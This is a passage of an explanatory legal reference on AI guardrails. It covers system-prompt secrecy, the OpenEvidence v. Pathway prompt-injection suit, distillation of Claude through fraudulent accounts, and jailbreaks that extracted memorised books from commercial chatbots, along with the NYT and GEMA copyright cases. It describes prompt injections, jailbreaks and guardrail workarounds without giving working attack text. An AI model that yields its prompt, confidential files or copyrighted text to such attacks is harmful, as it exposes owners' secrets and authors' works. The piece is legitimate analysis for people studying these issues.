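Of the three, confidential documents fit trade secret law best. The requirement that owners take reasonable measures to keep their information secret has worked fairly well for blueprints, customer lists and pricing models, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Connecting a chatbot to such documents doesn't make them less valuable, but it may weaken the owner's claim to have protected them.

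A parts supplier might connect its customer-service chatbot to a folder that holds both public manuals and each customer's discount. If a competitor asks what a large customer pays and the chatbot answers, the competitor has used no trick, and the supplier would struggle to argue that it had protected the figure. A line in the system prompt forbidding talk of discounts would help the supplier's case a little. Moving the discounts to a folder the chatbot can't read would help much more. An owner of confidential files has a stronger claim against an outsider who takes them through an indirect injection, as researchers showed was possible with Copilot, because the outsider had no permission to see them.

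Some leaks involve no jailbreak or injection, and better refusals would not stop them. Zhou and colleagues list attacks in which one customer infers another's prompts from small differences in a shared service's response times, and attacks that recover encrypted replies from the lengths of data packets.

A document can also end up in a model's weights if someone trains the model on it. Researchers have got fine-tuned models to reproduce long passages of books, and Beck Reed Riden warns that confidential files might be extracted the same way. A company that relied on a supplier's assurance that its models don't store training data might then have trouble showing it took reasonable measures. But the experiment used only books, and a file that appears once in the training data probably leaves much less trace than a famous novel.

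### How secret a system prompt can be

A system prompt is hard to keep secret because it is part of the chatbot's input while the public uses it. Usually only the model's training and the prompt's own instructions keep the model from repeating the prompt to a user who wants it. A filter on the output can block replies that copy the prompt word for word, but it may miss a paraphrase. Even if a chatbot never repeats its prompt, its behaviour reveals some of the contents. For example, anyone who asks the garden shop's assistant about ten different subjects will soon work out that it discusses only tools.

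In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, called being the first to get a new model's system prompt "a competitive sport". He added that developers had found it extremely hard to train a model that enforces the guardrails they want.

OWASP advises developers not to rely on keeping a system prompt secret. Anthropic, which publishes Claude's prompts, says that techniques for revealing them are not cybersecurity risks. Both positions make sense if a prompt contains nothing that would help an attacker. Putting a password in a system prompt is a mistake because refusal training can't reliably stop the model from revealing it. It is also a mistake to rely on the prompt to control who may see which records, since refusal training can't reliably enforce that rule and ordinary software can enforce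 it outside the model.

Anthropic can publish its prompts because a rival who copied them would still not have Claude, but a start-up that builds a product on another company's model may have little of its own except the prompt and the documents behind it.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. It sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in federal court on 26 February 2025.

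According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Mullie registered in September 2024 with the professional identification number of a real medical worker in Florida. That November, he allegedly sent dozens of prompt injections disguised as medical questions to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. OpenEvidence demanded by letter in December that Pathway stop. OpenEvidence said that Pathway then tried to regain access, and that investigating and blocking the accounts cost well over $5,000.

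OpenEvidence called its system prompt one of its "crown jewels", the product of years of investment and experiment. To show that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret, the company cited confidentiality agreements, encrypted code, access limited to a handful of employees, terms of use that banned extraction, and training the model to resist injection. Besides the trade-secret claim, it sued for computer fraud, bypassing copyright protections, breach of contract and unfair competition.

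Pathway argued mainly that it had obtained nothing. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying, in various wordings, that the question was outside its scope. OpenEvidence had quoted Mullie's messages but not the replies. It alleged that Pathway had acquired the prompt, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but cannot yet show. Pathway argued that an attempt is not enough, because the Act requires somebody to have acquired, disclosed or used the secret.

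Pathway Medical also argued that OpenEvidence had never identified the secret. OpenEvidence had compared the prompt to a brain, a blueprint and a constitution, but had not shown the text to the judge, even under seal. Some AI companies publish their system prompts, so a prompt is not automatically a secret. Pathway said OpenEvidence had to explain what in its prompt deserved protection.

Pathway defended the false credential by saying that Mullie was a licensed doctor in Canada, where doctors have no such number, and had used his real name and email address. It accused OpenEvidence's own staff of entering invalid numbers to try Pathway's product. Pathway also argued that the website was open to the public and that visitors never had to accept its terms of use. This argument is weaker for Mullie, who had registered, than for a visitor without an account. OpenEvidence allowed unregistered visitors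 only two questions a week, on a less capable model, so even 24 attempts would have taken them 12 weeks.

If Pathway's account is right, OpenEvidence's guardrail stopped an attempted direct injection. No jailbreak occurred, because the chatbot never produced the forbidden output.

In August 2025, OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint alleging an "elaborate conspiracy", according to Perko's *Defending the Algorithm™*. The same month, Doximity, which OpenEvidence had sued in June over similar conduct, announced that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case on 23 October without giving up the right to sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. A week later, OpenEvidence told another court that it had settled with a third competitor, Veracity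 Health. OpenEvidence and Doximity, which had also sued each other over alleged espionage and harassment, settled in October 2026, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026). Because OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case, the court did not decide whether a system prompt can be a trade secret or whether prompt injection is a way of stealing one.

### Whether typing can be improper means

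The argument on Pathway's side is that a company that puts a chatbot on the internet invites people to ask it questions, so a competitor who asks how it works is reverse engineering a product that is open to everyone. Fabio Marino, a lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that a user with legitimate access who simply asked the right questions could argue that there was no misappropriation. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers University, said that a ban on reverse engineering in the terms of service doesn't turn something easy to find out into a secret.

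US copyright officials have reasoned similarly about a different law, which forbids circumventing the technical locks on copyrighted works. According to Pathway, the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that adversarial prompts are not circumvention because they technically look the same as ordinary ones. The comparison is limited because trade-secret law can treat misrepresentation as an improper means even when nobody bypasses a technical lock.

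OpenEvidence therefore argues that prompt injection is a form of deception. The company compared testing a competitor's chatbot to tasting its soft drink, and injecting prompts to posing as a trusted supplier to get the recipe. A person who uses a false identity to talk a secret out of an employee also uses only words. Others in Marino's profession might answer that an employee has a duty to keep the company's secrets and a chatbot has no such duty. But the deception also targets the guardrails that the company built.

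Courts have sometimes found that watching something from a public place can be improper. In 1970, a US appeals court held that hiring a photographer to fly over a chemical plant under construction might be improper means, even though anyone could fly there. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg Law that such pictures, which were expensive then, are now free online. Whether a method is improper depends partly on how much protection an owner can reasonably provide. Goldman expects that a court will eventually find that a model maker did enough to protect its model, even though someone clever got around its defences.

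Lying about one's identity and disguising a question are separate acts, and the case for calling the lie improper is much stronger. If Mullie took another person's credentials, as OpenEvidence alleged, a court could condemn that without ruling on the prompts. Whether the prompts alone were improper should depend largely on how hard it was to get the chatbot to reveal its instructions. If it reveals them when someone asks politely, they are readily ascertainable. If it refuses and the user keeps disguising the request until it complies, the user knows that the owner wanted the text kept secret. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in the same guide for lawyers, note that courts usually protect hidden architecture far more than anything a user can see, which also favours the owner. Whatever the owner intended, though, the text is hard to call secret if many hobbyists can get past the refusal within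 an afternoon.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, collects its answers, and adjusts the student's weights so that the same answers become more likely. With text answers, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the teacher's answer | the question and the answer so far)

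where P is the probability that the student assigns. The loss is zero only if the student would have predicted every token of the teacher's answers with certainty. The student never receives the teacher's weights, and it can be much smaller. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

Distillation becomes a problem when a developer uses it on a competitor's model without permission. It could save the developer a lot of money. Beck Reed Riden cites reports that GPT-5 cost over $2 billion to develop, while R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed about $6 million of computing. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek built R1 partly by distilling ChatGPT. These figures exaggerate what distillation alone could save, because the $6 million covers only the additional computing for one model and leaves out earlier research.

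#### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
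| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning; tool use; coding; computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; use and coordination of tools |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the companies, for about 1%. A small number of exchanges can still be useful. The model s1.1, which Yong and Bach studied, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. DeepSeek allegedly got similar examples by asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. It also allegedly had Claude grade answers, so that its own model could learn from the grades.

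Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that ran large networks of false accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which need not look unusual. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns by their repetitiveness, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

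Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible, citing network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports controls on chip exports to China. It argued that the companies' rapid progress depended significantly on American models and so did not show that the controls had failed. The number of exchanges the companies collected doesn't establish that dependence, because it doesn't measure how much their models improved.

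In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

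#### The replies

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, replied to the June accusation in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He called distillation a technique used across the industry and said the allegations were meant to hold back China's progress, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article appeared. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China warned in September of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

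Tian's point about common practice has some support from an American competitor. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate, but the companies are accused of using false accounts to get a service that Anthropic had refused to sell them, which Musk's statement doesn't address.

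Anthropic also warned that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because a model trained only on helpful answers gets no examples of refusals, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's existing refusals. However, the distilled model's developer could add its own safety training.

#### Whether distillation bypasses a guardrail

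Most of these exchanges were not jailbreaks. Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt it saw is a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. Any paying customer could have sent it, and no guardrail was there to stop the answer. Anthropic objected to the purpose and number of the requests, which broke its terms of service, and to the false accounts, which got around its regional limits. Those limits are a form of access control, so the campaigns did defeat a guardrail, but they did so by misrepresenting the customer, much as someone using a stolen login does, and not by anything written to the model.

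Requests for Claude's reasoning are closer to jailbreaking. Anthropic says that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Wording a request so that a model reveals reasoning its developer trained it to withhold is a jailbreak. Asking the model to write a plausible explanation afterwards is not, unless the developer has also tried to block that. By the time of its February accusations, Anthropic had built classifiers to detect attempts to collect reasoning for training. If these classifiers also block requests, a request worded to get an answer past them would be a jailbreak too.

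Trade-secret law doesn't fit distillation well, for a similar reason. Claude's weights are secret, but the companies collected its answers, which Anthropic sells. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. A US appeals court held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because no person could have gathered so many by hand. It also thought that collecting quotes by hand would probably never be improper. By that reasoning, 16 million automated exchanges seem more likely to be improper than a few dozen typed questions.

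Sarah Tishler, who wrote Beck Reed Riden's analysis, thinks a court could easily apply *Compulife* to distillation. But the bot in that case gathered pieces of an existing database, whereas a student model is a new set of weights that behaves somewhat like the teacher. The teacher's owner would also have to prove how its model's answers were used. As Tishler points out, a company accused of training on them could reply that it only used them to check its own model, and the two uses look much alike from outside.

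A claim for breach of contract avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its answers to develop imitation frontier models, and Anthropic's terms contain similar restrictions. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the account holders here were often fictitious customers of a reseller. Tishler also asks about a start-up that builds on a freely available model without knowing that its maker had distilled it from someone else's. The start-up never agreed to the original developer's terms, and it is unclear how much investigation a court would expect of it when deciding whether it should have known.

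For now, Anthropic relies mainly on stricter identity checks, systems that look for coordinated accounts, and sharing what it finds with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model without making them worse for customers. None of these measures would stop a developer from buying conversations that other people have already had with Claude, which Martindale describes as much harder to prevent than direct collection.

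## Copyrighted works behind the guardrail

Copyright, unlike trade-secret law, protects works that anyone can read. Language models are trained on books, news articles and song lyrics, and can sometimes reproduce parts of them. Developers add guardrails to prevent this, so a copyright dispute may depend on text that a model produces only after someone has bypassed them.

### How a model memorises text

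In training, a model mostly learns general patterns, such as grammar and common facts. But if the same passage appears hundreds of times in the training data, the model may learn the passage itself. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call it extraction when someone gets the model to reproduce the text.

A long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it will produce a particular run of 50 tokens (about 38 words) roughly once in a quadrillion attempts. If it gives each one a probability of 0.99, it will produce the run about 60% of the time.

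OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit brought by authors, describes how the company tries to prevent verbatim output. OpenAI reduces memorisation by removing duplicate passages from its training data, which it has done since at least 2019, and by using training methods that discourage the model from learning individual texts. It also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and uses a filter to check output as the model writes it. These two guardrails leave any memorised text in the weights.

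Comparing every answer with trillions of words of training data would take too long, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact table for quickly checking whether a sequence is on a list. The filter never misses a listed sequence, but it sometimes flags one that isn't listed. With ten bits of memory per sequence and suitable settings, this happens slightly less than 1% of the time. OpenAI filled its list with sequences that its tests showed the models were more likely to repeat, so the filter doesn't cover memorised text that the tests missed.

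### What researchers recovered from four chatbots

Researchers had extracted training data from language models by 2021, and in 2023 they extracted passages of up to about 4,000 characters from ChatGPT. In 2025, another group recovered nearly all of a Harry Potter book from an openly available Llama model. These results left open whether anyone could extract whole books from commercial services, which have more guardrails.

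Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such services in August and September 2025. They tried 13 books, of which 11 were still under copyright in the United States. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

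| Model | Jailbreak needed to start? | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers mostly chose books that the Llama model was known to have memorised, so the results are weak evidence about an average book. They also used different settings for each service and warn against ranking the models by these figures.

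The "No" for Gemini needs qualification. Gemini answered the first request without a jailbreak, but a guardrail against reciting copyrighted material later interrupted some of its answers, and the researchers got around it. By this reference's definition, that workaround was also a jailbreak. Grok is the clearest case of a model that repeated a book without a jailbreak. It refused to continue only once in the main experiments, partway through *1984*.

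GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they tried harder, so the refusal did not mean that the model lacked the remaining text. As a check on their method, they also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could reproduce it.

Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their method in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the services when the 90 days ended.

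### Who made the copy

These disputes involve up to three copies of a work. The developer makes the first when it collects a book for training. The memorised text in the weights may be another, if a court accepts that weights can contain a copy. The last is the text on the user's screen. A jailbreak can reveal memorised text in the weights, and it raises the question of who is responsible for the text on the screen. It does not affect whether the developer was allowed to make the training copy.

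A developer can argue that the user made the copy in the output, because the user chose the book and defeated a guardrail meant to prevent such copying. *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) gives this argument some support. In that case, an appeals court in New York held that when customers recorded programmes on a cable company's remote video recorders, the customers made the copies, not the company.

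The comparison is imperfect, because the recorder held no copy of a programme until a customer chose to record it, whereas a model must have memorised a book before anyone can extract it. Ahmed and colleagues say this memorisation was necessary for all their successful extractions, including those that needed a jailbreak. They leave the legal analysis to others but note that adversarial use may be relevant to it.

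Even if the user made the copy, the developer may be liable for contributing to it. In spring 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let a claim of this kind go forward in The New York Times' case against OpenAI. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), Stein thought the plaintiffs' many examples and "widely publicized" reports of infringement by users made such infringement plausible, though the plaintiffs did not yet have to prove it.

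The effort needed to extract copyrighted text should affect how the user and developer share responsibility. If an ordinary request produces a chapter, the developer's responsibility is hard to deny. Extracting the Harry Potter book from Claude took a jailbreak and about $120 in fees, far more than the book costs in a shop. A user who does that bears more of the responsibility, and the output is unlikely to replace many sales, though this doesn't explain how the book got into the model.

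### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In a February 2024 motion, OpenAI accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force these results. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* still calls this "a clear misuse of our products" and says that people don't use ChatGPT that way. Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied in 2024 that the newspaper had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in March to make the Times hand over the prompts.

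Both sides could be partly right. Elaborate prompts are poor evidence of what ordinary readers receive, but they can be good evidence of what the model has memorised, as long as the prompts don't contain the text the model repeats.

OpenAI's evidence about ordinary use comes from a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news publishers' case states that its expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' own experts found even lower rates, and the longest passage anyone identified was 43 words long. At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would still contain about 1,200 instances, but most would be a few dozen words long.

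Adversarial tests recovered more text. OpenAI's expert sent over 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. Experts for the Times and two other groups of publishers used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that OpenAI had never released. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of less than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.6% of those would be about 157,000.

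The publishers say the sample can't be trusted. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting or compressing billions of conversations, replacing millions of those they requested, and hiding its ability to search its records. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that ChatGPT's records contain substantial copying of their work.

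Even a perfect sample would mostly measure how well the guardrails worked. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before it installed its filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those outputs should better show how often the model repeated articles without the filter, though other guardrails may have been in place.

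The main legal question is whether training on the articles was fair use, a US defence that permits some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was taken and the effect on the market. In June 2025, two judges in California found that training language models on books can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the writers who sued in those cases had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The Times is trying to show this for its articles.

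On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Judge Stein to decide central issues without a trial. The advertising trade publication PPC Land reports that in their motion, the publishers make claims about copied output only against Microsoft for now, because the claims against OpenAI depend on the request for penalties. The US government filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defence. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. Stein had not ruled on fair use when the article appeared on 11 November.

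### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has ruled on memorised text that a chatbot produced without a jailbreak. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songwriters. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's claim that simple queries made the chatbot reproduce large parts of the lyrics verbatim. Popular lyrics are easy for a model to memorise because they are short and appear on many websites.

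OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the output because their prompts had produced it. On 11 November 2025, the Munich court rejected this and held OpenAI responsible, noting how simple the prompts were. It granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

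The court also held that the memorised lyrics in the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o were themselves copies. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in the models. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains that the court did not apply this exception because the models had memorised the lyrics permanently, which goes beyond temporary copying for analysis.

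This second finding could matter more for jailbreaks than the first. A developer could argue that the ruling on output does not apply to its own model by showing that the model repeats a work only after a difficult bypass. That argument would be weaker against the claim that the weights contain a copy, because a successful bypass can show that they do. A better guardrail would make the copy harder to find but would not remove it.

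The Munich Regional Court recognised that removing text from a trained model is difficult, but still expected providers to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that providers may need output filters now and new licences or retraining for later versions. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court.

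### What a guardrail proves

OpenAI presents its guardrails as evidence that it wants its models to write new text. Ahmed and colleagues note that perfect safeguards may be impossible, in which case a fair standard might be "reasonable best efforts". By that standard, GPT-4.1's refusals count in OpenAI's favour even though determined researchers got past them, and the fact that Grok complied readily counts against xAI.

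Under US copyright law, a company that makes an infringing copy is liable even if it took care and meant no harm. Its state of mind mainly affects the damages, which are ordinarily capped at $30,000 per work but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Its knowledge can also matter when it is accused of contributing to infringement by its users.

The same guardrails can also be evidence that a developer knew its models could reproduce copyrighted text. To fill its filter, OpenAI tested which sequences its models were likely to repeat, so it knew that they could repeat at least some text. If a novelist's paragraph is on the filter's list, OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing that its models could reproduce it. Refusal training is much weaker evidence of such knowledge, because a developer can train a model to refuse all requests for long copyrighted passages without checking which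 ones it has memorised. GPT-4.1, for example, imitated the plot and characters of *A Game of Thrones* in the main experiment but did not reproduce any passage long enough to count.

Treating every guardrail as an admission of wrongdoing could discourage developers from testing their models. If testing for memorised text makes a developer more liable, a cautious lawyer might advise against it. US evidence law addresses a similar problem with repairs. An injured person generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was at fault, partly because owners might otherwise put them off. It is unclear whether a judge would extend this rule to copyright filters, especially to a filter installed before the copying in dispute.

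Knowing that copies exist does not necessarily defeat a fair use defence either. Google knowingly stored complete copies of millions of books for its book search, and a US appeals court held in 2015 that this was fair use. Users could see only short extracts, and the plaintiffs' experts could recover no more than 16% of a book. This guardrail helped Google's defence because it kept the search engine from replacing the books.

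OpenAI itself makes this comparison, since the publishers' experts recovered less than 4.4% of each affected article on average. The comparison would help Anthropic less if a court accepted the 95.8% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google also enforced its limits with ordinary software that withheld parts of each book from every user. Refusal training cannot guarantee that text will be withheld, so a developer that relies on it may have to show how well it works against people who try to get past it.

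A guardrail can therefore be evidence of both a company's knowledge and its care. The contents of OpenAI's filter are evidence of what the company knew. If the sample is reliable, the low rate of copying in ordinary conversations is evidence that its precautions worked. Neither settles whether OpenAI was allowed to copy the works for training.

### Whether a jailbreak breaks a digital lock

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The usual example is breaking the encryption on a film. A person can violate this ban without making an infringing copy, so it could in principle apply to a researcher who jailbreaks a model and publishes none of the copyrighted text.

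The ban on circumvention fits jailbreaks poorly. The law describes a measure that people get past by applying information or a process with the copyright owner's authority, as when a licensed player decrypts a disc. A chatbot's refusal provides no such authorized way through. The novelist whose book is in the model also usually had no part in setting up the guardrail. A company protecting its own text has an easier argument. OpenEvidence tried to protect its system prompt this way, but the case ended without a ruling.

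A guardrail against verbatim output may control copying rather than access. Section 1201 bans selling tools to defeat either kind of control, but it bans the act of circumvention only for access controls. A filter that lets a chatbot discuss a book but stops it from reciting long passages could count as either kind.

In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed a related claim in the OpenAI litigation. The publisher Ziff Davis had argued that OpenAI circumvented its robots.txt files, in which a website's operator asks automated programs to avoid certain pages. Stein compared such a file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A chatbot's guardrail does more than a sign because it usually withholds the text. But it does so by responding to ordinary language, and a jailbreak is also ordinary input to the model.

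#### The exemption that researchers did not get

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but bias and other harmful output from a model may not count as security flaws. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI research asked for another exemption, which would have protected people who bypass a model's protections to study these problems.

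The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. The Office recognised the importance of the research but concluded that section 1201 was not what impeded it. Researchers had mainly described obstacles created by the companies that run the models, such as suspended accounts, limits on use and terms of service, which an exemption from section 1201 would not remove. The Office also doubted that many of the methods involved circumvention at all, and Pathway later cited this reasoning in its defence against OpenEvidence. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

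Before the decision, Shayne Longpre and colleagues had described the same obstacles in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), arguing that fear of losing an account or being sued discourages independent testing. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow responsible disclosure rules, and to protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. This supports the Office's view that an exemption would not have solved the main problem. It also explains why the refusal left researchers exposed, since a company can still close an account or sue for breach of contract.

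The Office's reasoning gives some reassurance to people who test models only by sending prompts, but it does not bind a court as an exemption would. The reasoning offers less reassurance to someone who breaks encryption to reach a model's weights, because that looks much more like the conduct the law was written to forbid. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.
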